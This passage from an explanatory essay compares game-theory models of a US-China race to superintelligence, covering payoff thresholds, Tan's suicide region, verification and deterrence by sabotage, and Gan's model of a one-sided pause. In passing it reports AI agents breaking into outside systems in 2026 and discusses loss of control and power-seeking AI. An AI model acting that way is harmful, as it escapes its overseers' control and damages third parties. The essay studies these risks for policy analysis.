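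This is weak support. A single poll can't show a trend, and most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. The polls also asked whether people were worried, which tells us little about how a government ranks catastrophe against defeat. Governments may also have come to value the prize more highly over the same period, which would cancel some or all of the effect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which comes close to asserting *W* = 1. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the same team's plain summary of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

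### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

The American research organisation RAND has published a simpler model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets a smaller amount, *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

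(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating, which is 2.4 when *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is 4, neither wants to be the first to accelerate, and the result is a trust game. Abraham and colleagues don't claim to know which inequality holds, but they think countries will keep accelerating until both recognise the global risks and find a way to coordinate.

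If one country is already accelerating, the other does better by accelerating too, however large *c* is. The model assumes that both countries bear the full cost as soon as either accelerates, so joining in adds 2.4 to the second country's payoff at no extra cost. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations, and relaxing it can reverse the result. Suppose that one accelerating country creates a cost of 4 and two create a cost of 7. Joining the race then brings 2.4 but costs an extra 3, so holding back is best whatever the rival does.

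They also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI arriving in any given round with probability 1 − *p*. Until it arrives, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose each fixes its pace at the start. Mutual restraint is then stable if

Pausing serves a state's own interest when the interim return from joint restraint minus the interim return from accelerating alone is greater than ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

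With the numbers above and *c* = 1, the middle term is 1.4. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, restraint has to yield only about 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone, but at 50 percent it has to yield 1.4 more. A country may therefore hold back while AGI looks distant and accelerate when it looks near, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed. If countries can instead change course and punish each other, they may sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently after any violation. However, that threat also weakens as the last round approaches.

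Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike worsen the dilemma. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes existential risks that accumulate.

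An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, comes down firmly on the other side. Its author, a philosophy teacher, models a real halt, in which nobody builds superintelligence and both sides get 0. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and catastrophe is worth −*D*. If the winner loses control with probability *q*, a state that builds alone can expect

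(1 − q) − qD.

This is negative, and so worse than a joint halt, if *q* is above 1/(1 + *D*). A state that thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good should want a joint halt if the risk is above 10 percent. If it thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

As in the RAND model, halting is never the best reply to a rival that is building, unless catastrophe is certain. This conclusion depends on the basic version's assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first can stop any later system, so only the winner's mistakes matter. In the discussion below the essay, the author accepts that if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause a catastrophe, there would be a range of risks at which each side should halt whatever the other does.

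Suppose that the two projects fail independently and that the loser's AI, once out of control, is as likely to cause a catastrophe as the winner's. That range then begins at *q* = 1/*D*, or 11 percent when *D* is 9, and above that level a state should halt whatever its rival does. If the loser's AI is only half as likely to cause a catastrophe, the range begins at 22 percent. The trust game, which covered almost every risk above 10 percent, now covers only risks between 10 and 11 percent in the first case and between 10 and 22 percent in the second.

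These models differ much less than their titles suggest. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how a state weighs the danger of racing alone against the prize for doing so. If its rival races, whether a state should still hold back depends on how much danger its own project would add to what the rival is already creating. Abraham and colleagues put this added danger at zero, while Roussel and colleagues make it positive because a careful state may still finish first and so prevent the reckless one from winning.

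The risk added by a second reckless project depends partly on technical facts. It would be small if the first superintelligence could suppress all later ones, but large if two laboratories could each release something dangerous months before either had a decisive system. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they suggest that a developer doesn't have to win the race to cause harm.

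Young (2025), in *Who's Driving*, warns that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma unless someone intervenes. The paper proposes a consortium whose members share their models and lose access if they break the rules. The benefits of sharing grow as more developers join, so cooperation could eventually be the better choice for each of them. But the shared models would also speed up every member's progress, so the consortium is more an alternative to a pause than a way to arrange one.

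### Arguments from the danger of racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, defend the trust game model without estimating any probabilities. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should be afraid to race.

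The first danger they consider is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. A racing state could avoid attack only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. Well-informed rivals would understand the stakes, and they would probably notice the enormous data centres. If the rivals expect to win, the racing state can't be confident of victory.

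A state might also lose control of the AI it builds. An AI capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. There would be very little time to develop ways of controlling it, because AI would have to improve extremely quickly for one country to gain a decisive advantage before others could respond.

The last danger they describe is that winning the race would give overwhelming power to the few people who control the system, making a coup easier and perhaps ending the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. This is a strong reason for citizens to oppose a race, but a weaker one for self-interested leaders because they might expect to be among those few.

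Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with a table of payoffs. Joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and a joint race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice in every case and contradict the text.) With the corrected numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They therefore believe even imperfect verification could sustain an agreement.

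The 11 percent threshold depends on the payoff of 10 assigned to joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman choose the payoffs to express their conclusion that racing is extremely dangerous, and don't derive them from the three dangers. If joint restraint were worth 3, a state would need to be 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman do show that an advocate of racing can't treat superintelligence as powerful enough to end the balance between nuclear states yet harmless to the country that builds it.

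Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would end in an attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### The case for carrying on

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has objected that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence that China wouldn't stop, it pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a good argument against a one-sided pause but not against a joint one, since in a trust game, as in a prisoner's dilemma, a state should race if it expects its rival to race. To show that the race is a prisoner's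 dilemma, an opponent of pausing has to claim that the United States should keep racing even if it were certain that China had stopped.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to worry about safety will also realise that falling a few months behind could be permanent. He argued that secretly breaking an agreement would be too easy and too tempting. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI, because a country can keep nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked. A state that had stopped building AI would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks stopping makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

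*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that 50 percent is the right threshold only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. It also points out that the harm of defeat doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on how a joint halt compares with building alone, and a state that builds alone can't lose to its rival.

The objection does have force, however, because the harm of defeat affects how much a state has to trust its rival. Suppose that, in the essay's model, catastrophe is worth −9 and building carries a 20 percent risk. A state should halt if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will, when defeat is worth −1, but it needs to be 71 percent confident when defeat is worth −5. A government that greatly fears defeat can therefore prefer a joint halt to every other outcome and still be right to reject one if it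 cannot reliably check that its rival has stopped.

Katzke and Futerman describe a state that believes building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and that a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build, despite the danger to humanity. If it put the chance of China building at 5 percent, it would hold back.

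Winning may be worth less than supporters of racing suppose. Rendall and colleagues note that at most one side can win, and that it may not be the United States. They also cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, which would mean a lower *W*. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more broadly that companies and countries may be moving fast when it isn't clear that speed serves even their selfish interests. However, political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

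A leader's interests may also differ from the state's, though the models treat each state as a single player with one set of payoffs. One reader of the LessWrong essay observed that superintelligence might let an ageing leader avoid death, which would make winning quickly worth far more to that leader than to the country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents, who face election every four years, may put a short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest.

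The case for racing depends on the assumption that the rival is racing too. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they advise the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, a state that races because it wrongly believes its rival is racing may cause the rival to start. In a trust game, both sides would then be responding rationally to each other, but both would be worse off than if the first had waited.

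## When the first to finish ends the game

States choose when to deploy a dangerous AI system as well as whether to deploy it. A state that isn't ready to deploy today can reconsider next month, when it will know more about the risks. Being able to wait and learn should favour caution, but this depends on what happens to the state that comes second.

### The value of waiting

Economists call the chance to put off an investment a real option, and it has a value of its own. Suppose a lab can spend 100 to release an AI system that is equally likely to be worth 160 or 60, and a year of testing would show which. If the lab releases the system now, it expects to gain 10. If it waits, and releases the system only if it turns out to be worth 160, it expects to gain 30 (ignoring interest). More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the possible values are 200 and 20, the lab still expects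 to gain 10 by releasing now, but it expects to gain 50 by waiting.

Suppose that a competitor may take the whole market during the year of testing. In the original example, waiting is the worse choice if the chance of this is above two thirds. The competitor faces the same problem, so each has a reason to hurry, and signs that one is hurrying make the other more worried. If each is sure that the other is about to release, waiting is worth nothing to either, however much they would have learned.

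David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* tries to explain why the United States and China have sped up their development of AGI. By the usual logic of real options, they should delay it because there is great uncertainty about AGI.

### The suicide region

Tan's model has two states and one quantity that changes over time, the economic value of AGI, *V*. It follows the equation

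dV = μV dt + σV dZ,

where μ is the average growth rate, σ is the size of the fluctuations and dZ is a random shock. Either state can deploy AGI at any moment for a cost *I*, and the first deployment ends the game. The probability that the AGI is safe depends on the time τ spent on safety research:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ).

If λ, the rate at which safety research succeeds, is 0.2 a year, the AGI is 33 percent likely to be safe after two years and 86 percent likely after ten.

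If the AGI is safe, the second state gets a share *S* of its value and the first gets the rest. If it isn't, both suffer a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. A state that compares being first with being second can therefore ignore it, and prefers to be first if

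V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

A state with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would have to count the catastrophe. It would deploy only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. If π is 0.8, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the winner takes everything, so that *S* is 0, the thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. At a value of 20, the first state to deploy expects to lose 14 and the second expects to lose 20. Each would rather be first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If *D* rises to 500, the upper threshold rises to 137.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

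The region exists whenever *D* is greater than *SI*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)), provided *S* is below one half. The paper prints a different condition, which doesn't follow from its own thresholds. In a winner-takes-all race, any shared loss is enough to create the region. The random movement of *V* doesn't affect these results, because Tan compares the payoffs only at the moment of deployment. The model therefore shows the values at which states would rush, but not when they would rush.

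A state may deploy at a loss because it expects to lose more by waiting. Suppose both states expect a scramble when *V* reaches 37.5, with an even chance of being first. The winner would break even and the loser would lose 20, so each expects to lose 10. Either state would lose less by deploying before the scramble, at any value above 25. Because both can work this out, the scramble moves to 25, where each expects to lose 15. Deploying earlier is then better at any value above 18.75, and the same reasoning continues down to 12.5.

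This unravelling depends on the expectation that somebody will eventually deploy. If both states were confident that nobody would, each would get 0 by waiting at a value of 20, against a loss of 14 for deploying. With an even chance of being first when both try to deploy, the example contains several of the games described earlier:

| Value of AGI | Situation |
|---|---|
| **Below 12.5** | Waiting is best whatever the rival does |
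| **12.5 to 37.5** | Trust game |
| **37.5 to 62.5** | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Above 62.5** | The two states gain on average even if they scramble |

The suicide region is a trust game, in which an agreement can work by changing what each state expects the other to do. Tan therefore concludes too quickly that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Agreements are harder to sustain once *V* passes 37.5, because a state would then gain by deploying alone even if it fully trusted its rival to wait. If both states expect an agreement to fail at that point, it may start to fail sooner.

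Tan assigns the last threshold, 62.5, to a planner who cares about both states equally. That threshold is too low for anyone who also cares about the rest of the world, because the planner counts only the loss to the two states.

### Fear as a reason to hurry

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the harm from nuclear war counts fully against striking. With the same numbers, and π now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, a first strike would need a prize of 37.5, and the required prize would grow with the destructiveness of the war. In the AGI model, by contrast, waiting offers no protection from a rival's mistake. According to an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mutually assured destruction is then no longer a deterrent but "merely a baseline condition".

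Fear of catastrophe can even make a state move sooner if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Deploying first then adds a benefit of *D* × (own π − rival's π), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a state puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, the value at which it would deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it also thinks the catastrophe would be twice as bad, the value falls to 0. Two states can each believe they are more careful than the other, though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

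Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race by itself, because it would mainly raise estimates of *D*. However, a disaster could show that AI is harder to control than states had thought. If it lowered their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.5, the lower threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, and some deployments would no longer be worthwhile. The suicide region would still grow, because the upper threshold would rise by more, to 120.

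### Changing the prize and the penalty

More safety research shrinks the region directly. At π = 0.95, the thresholds in the example are about 10.5 and 15.8, so the region is roughly a fifth of its former width. But states in a race are reluctant to take the time that research requires.

Tan's other remedies change the payoffs. A regulator could make the first state to deploy pay a penalty if the AGI proves unsafe. The second state wouldn't pay, so the penalty doesn't cancel out. In a winner-takes-all race, a penalty of 2*D* raises the lower threshold to the planner's level, which is 62.5 in the example. The state would have to deposit the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe.

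Tan accepts that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. The deposit could be much smaller, as the paper also suggests, if the state forfeited it for any deployment without a safety certificate. Because the penalty would then be certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect in the example as a deposit of 200 forfeited only after a failure. Both versions need a regulator with power over states, and no such regulator exists.

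The states could also agree to share the prize. In the example, the region disappears if the second state gets 40 percent of the value, and if the shares are equal there is no advantage in being first. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which is a practical reason to offer it a share. But if winning is final, a promise to share is hard to believe, because the loser has no way to enforce it.

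If inspections show that the rival is years from deploying, a state has time to be careful, even at values inside the suicide region. But if they show that the rival is almost ready, a state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system in what it sees as self-defence. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

### The threat of future punishment

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. This can be true even in a prisoner's dilemma if the states expect to play again.

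The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute to supporters of racing can illustrate this. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose they play once a year, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff next year. A state that always holds back gets

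3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3 / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, which is worth

4 + 2δ / (1 − δ).

Holding back is better if the discount factor δ is above one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a joint race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit, so they lower its payoff from 2 to 1. This makes the punishment harsher, so the required discount factor falls to one third. A government that values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's would easily meet either condition.

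Root is less hopeful about repetition. In the RAND paper, playing again makes the competition worse, as do new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. Accumulating risks, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, open the way to restraint. But that restraint may take the form of cooperation on nonproliferation, which could leave both countries free to keep developing AI themselves.

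Risk that grows with every year of competition might discourage racing even though the shared catastrophe in Tan's model does not. Each state can reduce the accumulating risk by competing less, whereas in Tan's model a state can't reduce the danger by letting its rival go first.

### When there is no next round

The threat to race forever is empty if the cheater has already won. Suppose that a state which races alone for one round has a probability *w* of winning for good. The winner then gets 4 every year and the loser gets 0. If the cheater doesn't win, the joint race begins as before and is worth 2 a year. Holding back is now better only if

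δ > 1 / (2(1 − w)).

At *w* = 0 this is the earlier condition, that the discount factor be above one half. At 0.4 it has to be above 0.83. At 0.5 or more, holding back is never better, because no discount factor can be greater than 1. Greater patience doesn't change this, since a patient state also puts more weight on the many years after its victory.

A harsher punishment helps a little. If the joint race is worth 1 instead of 2, cooperation survives until *w* reaches two thirds. Beyond that, the cheater will probably never face the punishment, so making it worse has little effect.

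### Seeing the cheating in time

A round here lasts from when a state starts cheating until its rival finds out and responds. Suppose the cheater's hazard of winning for good is 6 percent a month. If nobody notices for a year, the probability that it has won is 51 percent, and states cannot sustain the agreement, however patient they are. If inspectors notice after three months, the probability is 16 percent and the required discount factor is 0.60 per three-month round. This is easy to meet because states discount less over three months than over a year.

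If a faster race doubled the hazard to 12 percent a month, inspectors would have to find the cheating within six weeks to keep the same odds. The hazard would also rise during takeoff, when the last months bring most of the progress, so inspectors would have less time to respond as capability grew.

Early detection is less useful if the cheater keeps its head start. The calculation assumes that the two states are level again once the rival responds. If the cheater's lead makes the joint race worth 2.5 a year to it, the discount factor required after three months of cheating rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The rival therefore needs a way to cancel the cheater's gain besides resuming development.

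### Doubts about a final victory

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to build AGI would win for good. A state may need AI many levels ahead of a rival's to dominate it completely. For example, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing often assume instead that some level of AI would give its owner complete dominance over everyone below that level.

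Getting that far ahead would be difficult. Military strength depends partly on how many drones and other weapons a country can build, and factories may not keep up with software. Extra computing power may also bring smaller and smaller gains, making it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. Followers can train their own models on a leader's outputs, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced states.

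To account for these doubts, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. A state now gains nothing by cheating, and racing is no longer a dominant strategy. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation would bring its own benefits, and the result is a trust game.

The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but small changes to them shift the point at which cooperation fails. If racing alone were worth 3.5, mutual restraint 3 and a joint race 1, cooperation would survive until the chance of final victory reached 80 percent, rather than two thirds as in the earlier example. It would still fail if victory were nearly certain.

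In Tan's model, the same doubts correspond to a larger *S*. If the second state can copy or steal enough to get 40 percent of the value, the suicide region in the example disappears without any treaty. Better security at the leading labs would remove this safeguard.

The strongest reply is that self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would dominate. This lowers the value of winning, but a state that thought its rival was about to start such a process might still prefer to go first, since it would be exposed to the rival's loss of control anyway.

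### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival could also stop the leader before it finishes. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. The three argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position.

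In the repeated game, sabotage lowers *w*, the chance that a cheater wins for good. If that chance is 60 percent, no agreement can last. If sabotage would stop half of those victories, the chance falls to 30 percent, and a discount factor above 0.71 is enough to sustain an agreement. The threat of sabotage deters cheating only if states that hold back are not sabotaged. In the single round of Root's game, both countries sabotage each other anyway, so neither gains by holding back.

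Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence could last. Strikes can destroy data centres, but they don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or designing better chips. In time, a dangerous project might no longer need a large data centre that an enemy could find. They expect deterrence to slow progress at the frontier only temporarily.

Threatening to attack a rival's project could also become more dangerous as defences improve. AI may help companies repair weaknesses in their software, and governments will probably guard their most important projects more closely. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only way left to stop a project. A state might then attack a data centre it wrongly believed was training a decisive system, and start a nuclear war. The threat would also fail if a state's leaders didn't realise that their project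 would provoke an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states preparing to fight each other with AI may train it to seek power, which would make it harder to control. They remain undecided about deterrence, partly because an unrestrained race could also lead to war and because the delay from deterrence would give safety researchers and diplomats more time.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If resilience made a state harder to defeat, it could lower *w* too, without anyone having to attack a data centre.

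## What a one-sided pause does to the race

A leader might stop voluntarily while its rival carries on. The games above show when it would want to stop, but not how long it could wait before losing its lead. Gan's model estimates that time in months. It tracks the gap between a leader and a follower through takeoff when the leader halts, slows down or keeps going.

### Why six months can become twelve

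The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it also gains from the leader's work by reading what the leader publishes, training on the outputs of the leader's models or stealing them. This second source is diffusion. The follower's speed is

a + δG,

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, and one that has drawn level has nothing.

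If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. Own research removes a fixed amount each month and diffusion removes a fixed share of what is left, so after *t* months the gap is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ,

where *G*₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG₀/a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* compares diffusion with own research when the halt begins.

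Suppose both countries gain one unit of capability a month and the leader is six units, or six months, ahead. If the follower gets 0.8 of its monthly unit from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research, δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, and *u* is 4. The catch-up time is then ln 5 / 0.133, or about 12 months.

| Months since the halt | Gap | Follower's speed per month |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| **3** | 3.5 | 0.67 |
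| **6** | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| **9** | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| **12** | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, then needs another six for the rest because it has less and less to copy. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would have caught up in six months.

Gan's model takes the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and its parameters are chosen so that a follower six months behind catches up in that time. For this to happen in the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. It is inferred from the estimated lead and catch-up time, and it is sensitive to those estimates. With the simple formula above and a catch-up time of 12 months, the share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an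 eight-month lead.

If the true share is lower, the follower catches up sooner. At 41 percent, a six-month lead would last 7.6 months in the full model. A follower that copied nothing and had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Some evidence suggests that diffusion is important. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* quotes Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by "large-scale distillation attacks", which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. But the claim includes no estimate of how much of their progress comes from copying, and Anthropic makes it while arguing for tighter controls.

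The leader can gain time by making copying harder. Halving δ extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Gan uses the first change to represent better security and the second to represent limits on hardware, without modelling what either would cost. Better security gives the leader more time because it takes copying away from a follower that relies on it. A lower diffusion share gave the leader less time because a follower that has kept pace with little copying must be a strong researcher, and a halt hardly slows it.

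### Slowing too far

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If its speed is *v*, the gap changes by *v* − *a* − δ*G* each month and moves towards

(v − a) / δ.

In the example, if the leader drops to half speed, the gap shrinks from 6 units towards 2.25. The follower never passes it, but if the leader later had to halt completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12. If the leader slows to 0.1, half the speed of the follower's own research, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months. The follower can't pass the leader by copying alone, because diffusion falls to zero once they are level.

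In Gan's full model, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match the follower's speed with only 1.7 percent of the computing power it normally uses for research, or 0.86 percent of its total. If the leader devotes 0.5 percent of its total to research, the follower overtakes it in about 20 months.

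These percentages are somewhat doubtful because they come from the assumed 12 months rather than from any study of Chinese labs. They also imply that a follower would make very little progress without a leader to copy. If Chinese researchers are better than this, the United States could lose its lead much sooner by slowing down.

Overtaking also matters less than it might seem in this model, because a paused leader keeps installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the leader does. After a 12-month halt, the leader has four times as much, which doubles its research speed. A takeoff that would have taken 18 months then takes about 11, so a year's halt at the start delays the end by only about five months.

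Even a leader that waits for 36 months, and falls behind after 12, still reaches TED-AI first, at month 39.6. This is because the follower's own research is slow, and it has nobody to copy once it is in front. But the leader would spend roughly two years in second place, which could be disastrous if the follower can use a temporary advantage to win a war or sabotage its rival.

The fast restart depends on investors continuing to pay for data centres while the leader is paused. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A pause that shook those expectations could also slow data centre construction. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out any effect of pacing on investment.

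### Using the pause

Delay makes the world safer only if someone uses the time for safety research. In Gan's model, this research builds knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. A year of safety research at the leader's normal effort multiplies later hazards by 0.36. If the leader halts and moves all of its capability research into safety, it learns a little over twice as fast, and a year of research multiplies later hazards by about 0.11. If it instead gives all its computing power to customers, it learns half as fast as normal, and the factor is about 0.6.

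The follower's AI could also cause a catastrophe. Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at normal effort. When both countries race at full speed, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 percent, with 67 percentage points coming from the leader and 13 from the follower. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers this to 29 percent if the leader works on safety during the pause, but only to 71 percent if it just serves customers.

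These results suggest that a one-sided pause could be very valuable, even though the follower catches up by the end of it. But they depend heavily on the assumption that extra computing power can speed up safety research this much. If alignment required an idea that nobody had thought of yet, the factor of 0.11 would be far too optimistic.

### Rules that backfire

Gan also compares rules that slow the leader without stopping it. Under a monthly risk ceiling, the leader slows just enough to keep its hazard below a limit and puts the freed computing power into safety. A delay rule, like Amodei's waiting period, keeps new models out of research for a time. When only the leader's frontier is considered, with no follower, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the delay rule lowers it to 68 percent.

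When the follower is racing, both rules make the world more dangerous. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the first column, the danger ends for everyone when one country reaches TED-AI, and in the last column, it continues until both do.

| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first | Points from the follower | Danger ends with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 80% | 13 | 99% |
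| **Monthly risk ceiling** | 97% | 47 | 99% |
| **Delay on using new models in research** | 87% | 36 | 97% |
| **25% of compute to safety, taken from customers** | 57% | 16 | 99% |
| **5% to capability research, 25% to safety** | 41% | 31 | 86% |
| **0.85% to capability research, 25% to safety** | 67% | 64 | 67% |
| **12-month pause with safety research** | 29% | 10 | 94% |

The ceiling and the delay rule backfire because they take effect late. Early in takeoff, the hazard is too low for the ceiling to bind, and progress is slow enough that a model several months old is almost as good as a new one. Near the end, both rules slow the leader sharply. It then spends months just short of TED-AI with very capable systems in use, while the follower, which has much less safety knowledge, gets close to it by copying. The leader's minimum catch-up time is 1.5 months under the ceiling and 3.9 under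 the delay rule, compared with 9.9 in a full-speed race.

Compute floors, the minimum shares of compute reserved for customers and safety research, apply throughout takeoff, so they slow the leader from the start. Much of the extra time passes while AI is still relatively weak, and the leader learns about safety before the dangerous part begins. The split suggested by the AI Futures Project, with 5 percent for capability research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 41 percent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

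A stricter floor can raise the total chance of catastrophe. Cutting capability research from 5 to 0.85 percent, just enough for the leader to finish first, reduces the leader's own contribution from 11 percentage points to 4. But takeoff lasts 47 months, which lets the follower draw level by the end, and the total rises to 67 percent. In Gan's model, American labs that agreed on a common research share would choose 0.06 percent if they had no foreign rival, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. If there were a rival, it would overtake labs at that share in about 14 months.

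In the fourth row, safety research rises to 25 percent by taking from customers rather than from capability research, so the leader keeps its full lead. The risk still falls from 80 to 57 percent in the first column. A government that rejects any slowdown could adopt this rule, though the companies would lose revenue.

Gan's ranking conflicts with what the AI Futures Project argued in August. The project criticised fixed shares of computing power because most of the extra time they gain comes at low capability. It preferred limits based on assessed risk because it wanted the extra time late in takeoff, when the risk is highest and more capable AI can help with safety research. But it conceded that extra time at low capability might be better if rivals can easily copy or steal models, which is the situation Gan describes.

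Gan's comparison is slightly unfair to late slowdowns because it assumes that safety research is no more productive with advanced AI than with weaker AI. The AI Futures Project expected that extra productivity to be one of the main benefits of slowing down late. Accounting for it might make the ceiling and the delay rule look less harmful, but the follower would still catch up. By December, Lifland was arguing for caps on research computing rather than Amodei's proposal to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety improvements.

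### When the danger ends

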